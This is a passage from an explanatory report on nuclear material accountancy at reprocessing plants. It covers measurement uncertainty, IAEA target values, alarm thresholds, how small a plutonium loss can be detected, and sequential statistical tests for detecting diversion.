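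These gains depend on the errors being independent. If the laboratory recalibrates with the same faulty reference standard, or both systems use the same incorrect tank calibration table, part of the error stays the same. The IAEA's manual therefore distinguishes short-term systematic errors, which change during the balance period, from long-term ones, which last throughout. In its example of the mixed-fuel plant, the balance uncertainty is 3.28 kg, with long-term systematic errors making up 64% of the variance, short-term ones 31%, and random errors 4%. If half of the systematic variance in the example plant's input persisted through every recalibration, quarterly recalibration would reduce the balance uncertainty only to about 38 kg.

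Recalibrating the instruments used for the inventories as well can add uncertainty, because the systematic errors in the opening and closing stock then no longer cancel. At the example plant, this would raise the result for quarterly recalibration from 29 kg to 30 kg, a small increase compared with the improvement in the input. At a plant with a large stock and a small throughput, the increase could outweigh the improvement.

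Better waste measurement makes little difference here because the plant discards only 40 kg of plutonium. If the waste contained 160 kg, a 25% error would be 40 kg, as large as the systematic error in the input. Improving waste measurement also matters more once the operator has reduced the larger errors.

Making fewer measurements can increase the uncertainty even when the calculation appears to contain fewer errors. In an example from the IAEA's manual, the mixed-fuel plant stops analyzing the plutonium oxide it receives and assumes that 87.5% of each container's weight is plutonium. The random error falls because the analyses no longer contribute to it. But every container now shares any error in the assumed fraction, and the balance uncertainty rises from 3.28 kg to 4.76 kg. A better fraction of 87.2%, based on past results, lowers it to 3.35 kg. An analyst who treated the assumed fraction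 as exact would miss this effect, which the manual lists as a common mistake.

A calculated balance uncertainty is an estimate and may be wrong. Croft and Burr compare two ways of estimating measurement error. An expert can add up the known sources of error or measure how widely results scatter around reference values. The observed scatter is typically larger than the sum of the known sources. Croft and Burr call the difference "dark uncertainty" because it comes from causes the expert has overlooked. Leaving it out of the calculation makes the balance look more precise than it is, which leads to more false alarms.

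US rules partly account for this problem. According to Croft and Burr, operators of plants in the lowest of three security categories must include variation from causes other than measurement in the uncertainty they report. For the two higher categories, the reported uncertainty covers only measurement error.

### Target values for individual measurements

Inspectors need a way to judge whether the measurement errors an operator uses are reasonable. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the random and systematic errors that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve in a single measurement under normal conditions. These values are not legal requirements, and an ideal laboratory could do better. For most established methods, the IAEA derives them from its records of operators' and inspectors'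 measurements of the same items, and outside experts then review them.

The selected values below are relative standard deviations.

| Measurement | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in an input tank, new high-throughput plant | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Volume in an input tank, older plant | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Density in an input tank | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Sampling of dissolved fuel | 0.3% | 0.2% |
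| Plutonium in dissolved fuel, isotope dilution with high-quality tracers | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium in dissolved fuel, hybrid K-edge densitometry | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Plutonium in pure compounds, coulometry | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, neutron counting | 10% | 5% |

To calculate the mass of plutonium in a batch of dissolved fuel, staff multiply the volume, the density and the measured plutonium fraction, so the relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With a new tank and isotope dilution, the systematic error of the input measurement is about 0.3%, or 24 kg over the example plant's year. Hybrid K-edge densitometry is quicker, but relying on it alone would raise the systematic error to about 0.55%, or 44 kg.

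If its inventory errors stayed the same, the plant would have a balance uncertainty of about 27 kg, or more than three significant quantities, even if it achieved the target values for input, product and waste. This estimate treats each systematic error as constant all year, which may overstate the uncertainty if the operator recalibrates. But it leaves out any systematic error in sampling the oxide powder, for which the IAEA has not yet defined a value.

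A European working group presented the first list of target values, for laboratory analyses, in 1979. The IAEA published its first international set in 1993 and revised it in 2000 and 2010. The 2010 revision prompted a debate over whether to keep random and systematic errors separate. Many laboratories had adopted an international guide and reported a single overall uncertainty for each result, and some participants wanted the target values to do the same. The IAEA's evaluators replied that they needed the two parts separately to calculate the uncertainty of a sum. In the example of 8,000 kg of plutonium with an error of 0.5% per batch, the uncertainty of the total is 2 kg if the error is random and 40 kg if it is systematic. As a compromise, the tables now give both parts and the total.

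Later work showed that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent and suited to different purposes. The 2022 revision added provisional values, called prospective values, for methods with too few past results. Experts base these on technical knowledge or experiments, and the IAEA intends to replace them once it has enough inspection data. A network of more than 100 experts now supports the process. *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA now updates values whenever the need arises, rather than about every ten years.

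The tables still have gaps where a plant's balance is often most uncertain. One table covers gamma-ray measurements of the total uranium or plutonium in an item, including those of waste drums and of uranium hold-up in process equipment. In the 2022 edition, only one row of that table, for a type of research reactor fuel, had any values.

### The expected uncertainty of 1%

The IAEA also has a much older set of figures for whole plants. In the 1970s, drawing on operating experience, it established the relative uncertainty that it expected each type of plant to achieve when closing a balance. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still lists them:

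| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

If the 1% is taken as a share of throughput, it comes to 80 kg for the example plant, or ten significant quantities, compared with 45 kg from the illustrative errors and 27 kg from the target values. The IAEA's worked examples from 1982 gave about 0.09% for the uranium plant and 0.21% for the mixed-fuel plant, already well below the expected figures for those types of plant. But those calculations were simplified and covered only measurement error.

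The IAEA acknowledges that the whole-plant figures reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago and that it has never revised them. It still regards them as usable overall limits, and its evaluators compare them with each plant's calculated balance uncertainty. From the late 1970s, work on measurement quality focused on target values for individual measurements, because a single percentage for a plant cannot show which instrument or method is performing badly.

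Better laboratory methods alone would not justify lowering the 1% figure proportionally, because it also has to cover waste and material left in the equipment, which remain hard to measure. But meeting the figure is little evidence that a plant could detect a loss that matters. The example plant would easily meet it, with a balance uncertainty of 0.56% of its throughput.

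## Setting the alarm and finding the smallest loss it can detect

Once inspectors know the balance uncertainty, they can decide how large a MUF should count as a sign of loss. The example plant had a MUF of 30 kg. Its balance uncertainty was 45 kg with the illustrative errors, 27 kg with the IAEA's target values and 80 kg with the IAEA's expected 1% of throughput. Most published estimates for large reprocessing plants start from the 1% figure, so the main calculations below use 80 kg.

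### The alarm threshold

Inspectors set the threshold by deciding how often they will accept an alarm when nothing is missing. The conventional limit is 5%. If measurement errors follow the bell curve and nobody has removed anything, the MUF averages zero, with a standard deviation of sigma-MUF (σ for short). Such a quantity lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5% of the time, so the rule is:

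signal a possible loss if MUF > 1.645 × σ

The test is one-sided because a theft can only raise the MUF. A two-sided test would split the 5% false-alarm probability between unusually high and unusually low values, raising the upper threshold to 1.96 × σ and making thefts harder to detect. Inspectors can look for large apparent gains separately.

For the example plant, the threshold is 1.645 × 80 kg = 132 kg. A MUF of 30 kg is far below this, and measurement error alone would produce a MUF of 30 kg or more in about 35% of years. Even if the balance uncertainty were 27 kg, the threshold would be 44 kg and there would be no alarm. The absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing is missing.

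### How large a loss the test would detect

Suppose that someone removes M kilograms of plutonium during the year and that the operator's figures are otherwise honest. Measurement errors scatter the MUF as widely as before, but now around M instead of zero. The test detects the loss if the MUF still comes out above 1.645 × σ. Measured in standard deviations, the average MUF is M/σ and the threshold is 1.645, so:

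detection probability = Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point x standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1.645) is 95% and Φ(−1.645) is 5%. If M is zero, the formula gives the false alarm probability of 5%. If M equals the threshold, the detection probability is 50%, because errors are as likely to push the MUF below the threshold as above it.

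For a detection probability of 95%, M/σ − 1.645 must equal 1.645, so:

smallest loss detected with 95% probability = 3.29 × σ

The first 1.645 × σ limits the false alarm rate to 5%, and the second limits the chance of missing a loss to 5%. For a detection probability of 90%, the lower end of the IAEA's planning range, the multiplier is 2.93.

At the example plant, with a balance uncertainty of 80 kg, the results are:

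| Plutonium removed in the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 234 kg | 29 | 90% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that an operator who diverts any amount of material runs some risk of detection. For large amounts, the risk could deter diversion. But taking 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only from 5.0% to 6.1%, so someone who knew the plant's balance uncertainty would have little to fear from the annual balance.

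To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, inspectors would have to lower the threshold to 8 − 132 = −124 kg. They would have to raise an alarm even when staff found 100 kg more plutonium than the books showed. With no loss, the MUF would exceed this threshold in about 94% of balances.

Better measurements help less than one might hope:

| Balance uncertainty | Alarm threshold | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
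|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg (1% of throughput) | 132 kg | 263 kg | 6% |
| 45 kg (illustrative errors) | 74 kg | 148 kg | 7% |
| 27 kg (IAEA target values) | 44 kg | 89 kg | 9% |
| 2.4 kg | 4 kg | 8 kg | 95% |

To detect the loss of one significant quantity with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, the plant would need a balance uncertainty of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its yearly throughput. This percentage is less than a third of the systematic error that the IAEA's target values allow for coulometry, one of the most accurate ways to analyze pure plutonium compounds.

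An alarm is also weaker evidence of theft than one might expect from a 5% false alarm probability. Suppose that one balance in 100 has a loss of 263 kg and the rest have none. In 10,000 balances, the test would raise an alarm in 95 of the 100 with a loss and in 495 of the 9,900 without one, so only about 16% of the alarms would be real. If the losses were 8 kg instead, about 1.2% of the alarms would be real, so an alarm would barely raise the probability of a loss above the original 1%.

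### Marvin Miller's estimate for an 800-tonne plant

Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineering researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar calculation in 1990. The Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, published his paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, another American advocacy group, revisited Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

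Miller used a quantity that the IAEA called the expected accountancy capability, E, the smallest loss that it could expect material accountancy to detect:

E = 3.29 × δ × A

A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between physical inventories, and δ is the relative uncertainty of the measured inputs and outputs. For an 800-tonne plant like Rokkasho, Miller took δ as 1% and found that E was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

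The example plant's figure is 263 kg because its fuel is assumed to be 1% plutonium. Miller's figure of 246 kg corresponds to a plutonium throughput of about 7,480 kg a year, which suggests that Miller assumed a plutonium content of about 0.93%. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed 0.8% and got 211 kg for a plant of the same size. All three estimates use essentially the same formula and the same 1% uncertainty.

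On Miller's figures, the test would raise an alarm at a MUF of 123 kg, and a loss of 246 kg would trigger this alarm 95% of the time. Neither figure gives the probability that a particular alarm is due to theft, which also depends on how common thefts are. Lyman is therefore misleading in describing the 246 kg as the amount that a diversion must exceed before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had occurred.

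The 1% assumption matters more than the plutonium content. The IAEA has never revised its expected uncertainty of 1% for reprocessing plants, so the figure is poor evidence of whether measurements have improved. Lyman nonetheless took the fact that it was still 1% in 2001 as perhaps the best sign that measurements had hardly improved since 1990.

Estimates for particular plants are lower, but not low enough to change the conclusion. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a 1987 analysis of THORP, a British reprocessing plant with a capacity of 1,200 tonnes a year. The plant's designers aimed for a balance uncertainty of about 6.7 kg after washing it out. Even if they had achieved this, the smallest loss detectable with 95% probability would have been 22 kg, almost three significant quantities.

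Shirley Johnson, who formerly headed the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that the system could not come close to detecting one significant quantity, even with an overall measurement uncertainty of 0.7–0.8%. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), a study critical of the IAEA, reports her acknowledgment. With that uncertainty, a loss at the example plant would have to reach 184–211 kg to be detected with 95% probability.

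### The accountancy verification goal

Through the mid-1980s, IAEA safeguards at a reprocessing plant had to meet a goal that took these limits into account. This accountancy verification goal was 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3% of the plant's annual plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. The 3.3% came from multiplying the expected uncertainty of 1% by 3.29 and rounding up.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the 8 kg figure applied to plants that processed up to about 30 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The only larger plant under full and continuous safeguards was at Tokai in Japan, with a capacity of 90 tonnes a year. If its fuel contained 0.8% plutonium, its goal at full capacity was about 24 kg, or three significant quantities. For the example plant, the goal would have been 264 kg.

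Meeting the goal at a small plant therefore meant that inspectors could probably detect the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb, but at a large plant it meant only that the measurements were about as good as the IAEA expected.

Inspectors also tested whether the MUF was statistically significant and whether their own measurements differed significantly from the operator's. They had to investigate any significant discrepancy. However, the Office of Technology Assessment found that the data on measurement errors were often incomplete or too poor to support firm conclusions. Without a reliable estimate of the uncertainty in the material balance, inspectors could not calculate a meaningful alarm threshold or detection probability, and they rarely had strong grounds for challenging an operator's figures.

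The IAEA phased out the accountancy verification goal, and the revised Safeguards Criteria it introduced in 1991 did not mention the goal. Some observers saw this as an attempt to strengthen accountancy standards. Lyman suggested it could equally be a way of concealing how poorly conventional accountancy performed. Dropping the goal removed a published figure that rose with the size of the plant, without changing what a balance could detect.

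The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines the inspection goal under the Safeguards Criteria in terms of one significant quantity, whatever the size of the plant. The goal covers the inspection activities the Agency must carry out to conclude that nobody has diverted that much material over the balance period. The criteria are a detailed list of tasks, such as checking records, counting items, taking measurements and reviewing camera footage.

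The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the IAEA attained 69% of its inspection goals at major facilities in 1992. Attaining a goal did not mean that measurement had a 90% probability of detecting a loss. A failed camera or a late sample could cause the IAEA to miss a goal, but inspectors could also complete every required task at a large plant whose annual balance had only a 6% chance of revealing a loss of 8 kg.

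### Whether the detection goals are standards or planning guides

Critics and defenders of the IAEA broadly agree on this arithmetic. They disagree about whether it shows that safeguards at large plants have failed.

Miller thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria. In Miller's view, meeting them would keep international safeguards credible and help ensure that national accounting systems were strict enough to deter theft by groups within a country. Lyman agrees and adds that small losses matter more when the thief may be a terrorist group. A state that wants an arsenal may have other ways to obtain plutonium, but a terrorist group might need only enough for one or two bombs.

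Kuperman and colleagues argue that when the IAEA's safeguards could not meet the standard, the agency lowered it to what existing methods could achieve. They want governments to hold off building or expanding plants that handle weapon-usable material, especially in countries of proliferation concern, until safeguards can meet the stated goals.

The history of the goals partly supports the other side. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts that advises the IAEA, proposed the numerical values in 1977. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the group carefully described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, not as requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them as such. Cochran has no interest in excusing the Agency, since the same paper argues that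 a country with a large declared reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity within about a month without detection.

Defenders also point out that accountancy is only one layer of safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that looking only at measurement precision underestimates the effectiveness of safeguards as a whole. A thief needs a physical route to take plutonium out of a reprocessing plant, and seals, cameras and checks of the plant's design can block or expose many of these routes. Johnson drew a similar conclusion from the figures for Rokkasho in 2009, writing that the IAEA required additional measures because the measurement uncertainty was large.

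These other layers would have to provide nearly all of the detection capability. Suppose the IAEA wants a 90% chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg from the example plant, and that the annual balance and the other layers succeed or fail independently. The balance misses the loss 94% of the time, so the other layers must detect it with a probability of about 89%, compared with 90% if there were no balance.

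The Office of Technology Assessment found it very difficult to quantify how much the other measures contribute. It concluded that unless the IAEA could show that these measures detect diversion with high confidence, the agency would have to admit that it could not safeguard a large plant to the standard it applies at smaller ones. This seems a fairer test than requiring the annual balance to detect a loss of 8 kg on its own. It also puts the burden of proof on the IAEA, because a high detection probability from seals and cameras is harder to calculate than a low one from accountancy.

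The IAEA (2014) said, when explaining its state-level approaches, that nuclear material accountancy and its verification in the field would remain at the core of safeguards. If so, inspectors need to know what accountancy can detect at each plant, even if the goals are only planning guides.

Kuperman and colleagues also object to relying on a broad evaluation of the state. When the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may relax some checks at declared plants, on the reasoning that a diverter would need a secret facility to process the material. This reasoning holds only if the IAEA can find every such facility and nobody can send the material to another country for processing, and the critics doubt both assumptions.

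The dispute is therefore partly about which threat matters most. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that diverting material from safeguarded civil plants was probably not the easiest or most efficient way for a state to obtain weapon material. That is less reassuring about an employee or terrorist group that could steal plutonium but could not build a reprocessing plant.

### Accepting more false alarms

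Lyman argues that the IAEA's conventional targets for detection and false alarms are not strict enough after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Travelers have accepted more sensitive airport screening, and occasional false alarms, to prevent another attack. Lyman thinks the IAEA should likewise accept more false alarms to detect more diversions.

For the example plant, again with a balance uncertainty of 80 kg, the effect would be:

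| False alarm probability | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 186 kg | 1.3% | 318 kg |
| 5% | 132 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 20% | 67 kg | 23% | 199 kg |
| 30% | 42 kg | 34% | 174 kg |
| 50% | 0 kg | 54% | 132 kg |
| 94% | −124 kg | 95% | 8 kg |

Raising the false alarm probability from 5% to 20% makes an alarm almost four times as likely when 8 kg is missing, but nearly all of the increase comes from alarms that would have occurred without a loss. The chance of an alarm is 20% in a year with no theft and 23% in a year when someone takes 8 kg. Choosing one year in five at random for a full investigation would work almost as well. With a balance uncertainty of 27 kg, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would rise to 29%, still close to the false alarm probability of 20%.

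The proposal helps more with detecting large losses. If someone took 80 kg, accepting a 20% false alarm rate would raise the probability of detection from 26% to 56%. That could matter to a state hoping to remove ten bombs' worth of material in a year, but it would not help detect the small thefts that most concern Lyman.

Material balance accounting works best at smaller plants with accurate measurements. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a plant that could detect a loss of 16 kg with 95% probability and 5% false alarms, which implies a balance uncertainty of about 4.9 kg. At the usual threshold, which is 8 kg for this plant, the test would detect a loss of one significant quantity, also 8 kg, half the time. Halving the threshold would raise the probability of detecting that loss to 79% and the probability of a false alarm to 21%. With an annual balance, inspectors would have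 a false alarm about once every five years instead of once every 20 years.

The burden of a false alarm depends on what happens after it. At an airport, staff can usually resolve one within minutes by opening the bag. At a reprocessing plant, inspectors may need to recheck a year of records, take new samples and measure the plutonium left in the equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the extra alarms from a lower threshold to lead to a more rigorous search for errors rather than a diplomatic crisis. But it warned that if frequent false alarms made inspectors take these searches less seriously, detection could end up worse than before. Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, report that high false alarm rates have led operators to ignore alarms or even switch off detection systems.

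## Choosing how often and how finely to balance

A yearly balance at the example plant would miss a theft of 80 kg about three times in four, and any alarm could come a year late. The operator could close the balance more often or divide the plant into smaller areas. Either way, less plutonium passes through each balance, so each MUF has a smaller uncertainty. Both changes help to detect a large sudden loss but not a small steady one.

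### Balancing while the plant runs

In near-real-time accountancy, staff close a balance every few days or weeks without stopping or draining the plant. They measure the plutonium in whichever tanks it is in, and use a computer model to estimate what they cannot sample. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that perhaps 10% of the stock is in equipment that staff cannot measure directly, such as evaporators. The process area at Britain's THORP plant could hold nearly 600 kg of plutonium, but more than 80% of it might be in measurable tanks.

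The material balance equation stays the same, but inspectors receive a sequence of MUF values instead of one a year, and they can test the sequence for sudden jumps and trends.

Shortening the balance period reduces the error from throughput but not the error from the stock, which staff must then measure far more often. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) modeled a plant that takes in about 250 kg of plutonium in a five-day working week. The uncertainty of a weekly balance was 4 kg. The errors in the opening and closing stock alone came to 3 kg, so daily balances would have been only slightly more precise than weekly ones.

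### Why extra balances do not help against a patient thief

Rudolf Avenhaus and J. L. Jaech showed in 1981 that inspectors are no better at detecting the hardest-to-detect loss with twelve monthly balances than with one yearly balance, even though the monthly balances give them more information.

Their theorem treats safeguards as a game in which the inspector chooses a statistical test and a diverter who wants a fixed total amount chooses how much to take in each period. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, explains that the analysis has to assume a diverter who minimizes the risk of detection. The theorem fixes the false alarm probability for the whole year and compares only the detection probabilities. This avoids the objection critics had raised that game theory needs numbers nobody has, such as how much a state would lose by being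 caught.

Suppose first that the inspector somehow knows the amounts m₁, m₂, … mₙ that the diverter takes in the n periods. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, then gives the best possible test. If the balances are independent and each has the same uncertainty s, the inspector should add up the MUFs, giving each one a weight proportional to the amount stolen in that period. With a 5% false alarm probability:

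detection probability = Φ(√(m₁² + m₂² + … + mₙ²) / s − 1.645)

The diverter wants this to be as low as possible. For a fixed total M, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the amounts are equal, at M/n each. The formula then becomes:

detection probability = Φ(M / (s × √n) − 1.645)

But s × √n is the uncertainty of the balance for the whole year, so this is the detection probability of the yearly test. When the thefts are equal, the best test gives the MUFs equal weights, so the inspector adds them up. The intermediate inventories cancel in that sum, which makes the best test the same as the yearly test.

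The yearly test's probability of detecting a diversion depends only on the total stolen, so the diverter cannot lower it by changing the pattern of thefts. If the thefts are equal, no other test does better. The yearly test therefore has the highest detection probability that an inspector can guarantee without knowing the pattern.

Avenhaus and colleagues give a more general version for balances that have different uncertainties or share errors. In the least detectable pattern, the diverter takes more in periods that contribute more to the uncertainty of the total, rather than exactly the same amount in each. The best test against this pattern is still the plain sum of the balances.

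Avenhaus and Frick had already proved, in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* (1974), that if inspectors test each balance separately, a single inventory period always gives a higher guaranteed detection probability than any larger number. If every inventory has the same measurement error, the detection probability eventually falls to the false alarm probability as the number of inventories grows, at which point the tests are no better than sounding an alarm at random.

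### What monthly balances gain and lose

Suppose the example plant's yearly uncertainty of 80 kg comes from 12 independent monthly errors of equal size. Each month then has an uncertainty of 80 / √12 = 23.1 kg. To keep the false alarm probability at 5% for the whole year, the inspector can allow a false alarm probability of only 0.43% each month, which puts the monthly threshold at 2.63 standard deviations, or 61 kg.

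A thief who takes 263 kg in equal monthly amounts removes about 22 kg a month, far below that threshold. The table gives the chance of at least one alarm during the year.

| Balances a year | Uncertainty of each | Alarm threshold | 263 kg taken evenly over the year | 100 kg taken within one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 kg | 132 kg | 95% | 35% |
| 2 | 57 kg | 111 kg | 87% | 44% |
| 4 | 40 kg | 89 kg | 73% | 62% |
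| 12 | 23 kg | 61 kg | 43% | 96% |
| 52 | 11 kg | 34 kg | 19% | over 99.9% |

Closing the balance monthly instead of yearly raises the chance of detecting a sudden loss of 100 kg from 35% to 96%, and the alarm comes within weeks. But it lowers the chance of detecting the steady loss of 263 kg from 95% to 43%. If the thief takes the 100 kg over three months instead of one, the monthly tests detect it 34% of the time, about as often as the yearly test. If the thief spreads it over all 12 months, they detect it 13% of the time. For a loss of 8 kg within one period, the chance of an alarm stays at about 6% however often the plant closes its balance.

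The guarantee matters most if the diverter is patient and well informed, and a real diverter may be neither. Taking equal amounts all year requires continued access to the material and risks being seen each time, and a state in a hurry for a weapon could not wait. The yearly test is also too slow to meet the customary detection time of one month for separated plutonium. Inspectors therefore have reasons to accept a lower guaranteed probability of detection to get earlier warning.

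Avenhaus and Frick suggested first setting the lowest acceptable detection probability, then taking as many inventories as that allows. If inspectors at the example plant insisted on a 70% chance of detecting the steady loss of 263 kg, they could separately test at most four balances a year. Taking more inventories does not always lead to earlier detection, because it gives more chances to raise an alarm early but makes each separate test less likely to raise one. In Avenhaus and Frick's numerical example, an intermediate number of inventories gave the shortest expected detection time.

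The value of detecting a diversion sooner is a matter of judgment and can't be calculated from a formula. As Avenhaus points out, someone has to decide how much more important it is to detect a diversion after one inventory than after the next.

### Dividing the plant into smaller areas

The same argument applies to dividing a plant into smaller balance areas. If the operator splits one area into two, the plutonium passing between them counts as an output of the first and an input of the second. A reading that is 5 kg too high makes the first area's MUF 5 kg too low and the second's 5 kg too high. Adding the two MUFs cancels the error and gives the balance for the whole plant. This sum is again the best test for detecting a diverter who takes a little from each area. Testing the areas separately adds the transfer error to both balances, so the inspector must use a higher threshold in each.

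Smaller areas help inspectors locate a loss and make a large loss from one place easier to see. They also create more paperwork, because each formal balance area needs its own reports. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that safeguards specialists had once expected more areas to make safeguards more effective, but had since moved toward collecting more data within each area. Frequent balances and process monitoring, which Rokkasho also uses, can narrow a loss down to a small part of the plant without adding formal areas.

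The original theorem covered only random errors. Sandia National Laboratories reports that Burr and Hamada later included systematic errors and reached the same conclusion, that more frequent balances and smaller areas do not raise the probability of detecting a protracted loss.

The drawback of extra balances depends on how much of the error is systematic. Suppose the whole 80 kg came from one calibration error that stayed the same all year, the opposite extreme from 12 independent months. Every month's MUF would be wrong by the same amount, typically 6.7 kg. Monthly tests would detect the steady loss of 263 kg 95% of the time, as often as the yearly test, and would almost never miss a sudden loss of 100 kg. Real plants fall between the two extremes, so how much inspectors gain from frequent balances depends on how well their tests make use of errors that persist from one balance to the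 next.

### Three ways to test a sequence

The simplest method is the cumulative MUF test. After each balance, the inspector adds the latest MUF to the sum of the earlier ones and compares the total with a threshold, which rises as errors accumulate. An alarm can come at any balance, and the total also estimates how much is missing. Because the final sum is the yearly balance, this test keeps most of the yearly test's power against a steady loss. It is weakest when the thief takes everything in the last period, because the earlier tests use up part of the 5% allowance for false alarms before any material is missing.

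Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page developed for industrial quality control in the 1950s, is designed to find the point at which a sequence changes. The inspector keeps a running score:

new score = old score + latest MUF − k, or zero if the result is negative

An alarm sounds when the score exceeds a limit h. Suppose k is 2 kg, h is 8 kg, and five successive MUFs are −6, −4, +5, +6 and +4 kg. The successive scores are 0, 0, 3, 7 and 9 kg, so the fifth balance triggers an alarm. The plain sum of the five MUFs is only 5 kg, because the two early apparent gains offset most of the later shortfall. Resetting the score to zero prevents this offset. The inspector can adjust k and h to make the test more sensitive to either sudden or gradual losses.

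If such a test runs indefinitely, it will eventually produce a false alarm. Quality engineers therefore set the limit by the average time between false alarms. For the separate monthly tests above, each with a false alarm probability of 0.43%, that average is 234 months, or about 19.5 years. The IAEA must draw conclusions at regular intervals, so safeguards studies often fix the probability of a false alarm over a set number of balances instead.

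Successive MUFs are not independent, which complicates all of these tests. If staff measure 3 kg too little in the inventory between two periods, the earlier MUF comes out 3 kg too high and the later one 3 kg too low. A lasting calibration error has the opposite effect and pushes all the MUFs in the same direction. Transforming the MUFs into independent residuals deals with both effects:

residual = latest MUF − the MUF predicted from all the earlier ones

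The prediction uses the known correlations between balances. K. B. Stewart arrived at this method in 1958 by asking whether a new period should open with the measured stock or the book stock. Stewart took a weighted average of the two that favored the more precise figure. Later researchers reached the same transformation through the Kalman filter, an engineering method for updating an estimate as new data arrive.

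After many balances, the prediction includes most of the calibration error. If a plant's MUF has been about 2.5 kg every week for months, the inspector expects roughly 2.5 kg again, and a MUF of 6.5 kg leaves a residual of about 4 kg. Inspectors can test each residual separately, which works best for sudden losses, or apply Page's test to the residuals, which also detects losses that begin partway through the sequence and continue. A theft under way since the first balance becomes part of the prediction, so these tests may miss it.

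Avenhaus and colleagues compared how well the methods detected a loss of 19.9 kg over two weekly balances. If the thief took half in each week, testing the sum of the two MUFs detected the loss 95% of the time, the cumulative test 94% and separate tests of the residuals 88%. If the thief took everything in the second week, the residual tests detected the loss 99.9% of the time and the cumulative test 93%.

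Another approach is to test every run of consecutive balances, since the inspector does not know when a theft began or ended. For 25 balances there are 325 such runs. Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982), in *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, combined the results into a single score and used simulation to set a threshold with a 5% overall false alarm probability. When a sudden loss was about three times the uncertainty of a single balance, their method detected it 53% of the time. Testing only the balance with the loss would have detected it about 92% of the time, but the inspector would have to know in advance which balance that was. The score also indicated when the loss had happened.

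### The Karlsruhe simulations

The weekly balances in the study by Avenhaus and colleagues came from a detailed comparison at the nuclear research center in Karlsruhe. Their model plant processes 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel and 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. Each working day it handles three input batches, two product batches and one waste batch, and it holds about 450 kg of plutonium in process. The random and systematic errors are 1% each for input measurements and 0.2% each for product measurements. The simulations covered 60 weekly balances, or a year and a half of operation at 200 working days a year, with no recalibration. Each test had a 5% false alarm probability over the whole period.

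Because the systematic errors persist, the balance for the whole period has an uncertainty of 154 kg, compared with 4 kg for a single week. If the plant recalibrated everything after each week, the uncertainty for the whole period would be about 21 kg.

The simulated thefts followed several patterns. Some continued for 40 consecutive balances, some came in two blocks of six balances, and others occurred in every fifth balance, eight times in all. The simulations also included a steady loss in all 60 balances. The table gives the detection probabilities for one version of each pattern.

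| Loss | Cumulative MUF test | Page's test on the MUFs | Separate tests of residuals | Page's test on residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg over balances 11–50 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 24.5% | 95.7% |
| 50 kg over balances 20–25 and 45–50 | 6.5% | 9.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg in every fifth balance from 11 to 46 | 6.4% | 9.4% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| 50 kg over all 60 balances | 8.5% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
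| 500 kg over all 60 balances | 90.3% | 94.4% | 21.9% | 26.4% |

A thief who takes 1.25 kg a week for 40 of 60 weeks will almost certainly trigger an alarm from Page's test on the residuals, but one who takes 0.83 kg a week for all 60 weeks is about as likely to trigger one as an honest operator. The weekly amounts are similar, but only in the first case can the test compare weeks with theft to weeks without. When theft occurs every week, the loss looks like the error of a slightly inaccurate instrument.

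When the 40-week theft began with the first balance, Page's test on the residuals typically raised no alarm until after the thefts had stopped. The MUF then fell below its predicted value, and the test detected the drop because it responds to changes in both directions. With two blocks of six thefts, the test raised an alarm on average within five balances of the first theft. A leak, like the one at THORP, also has a definite beginning, so this kind of test is well suited to detecting it.

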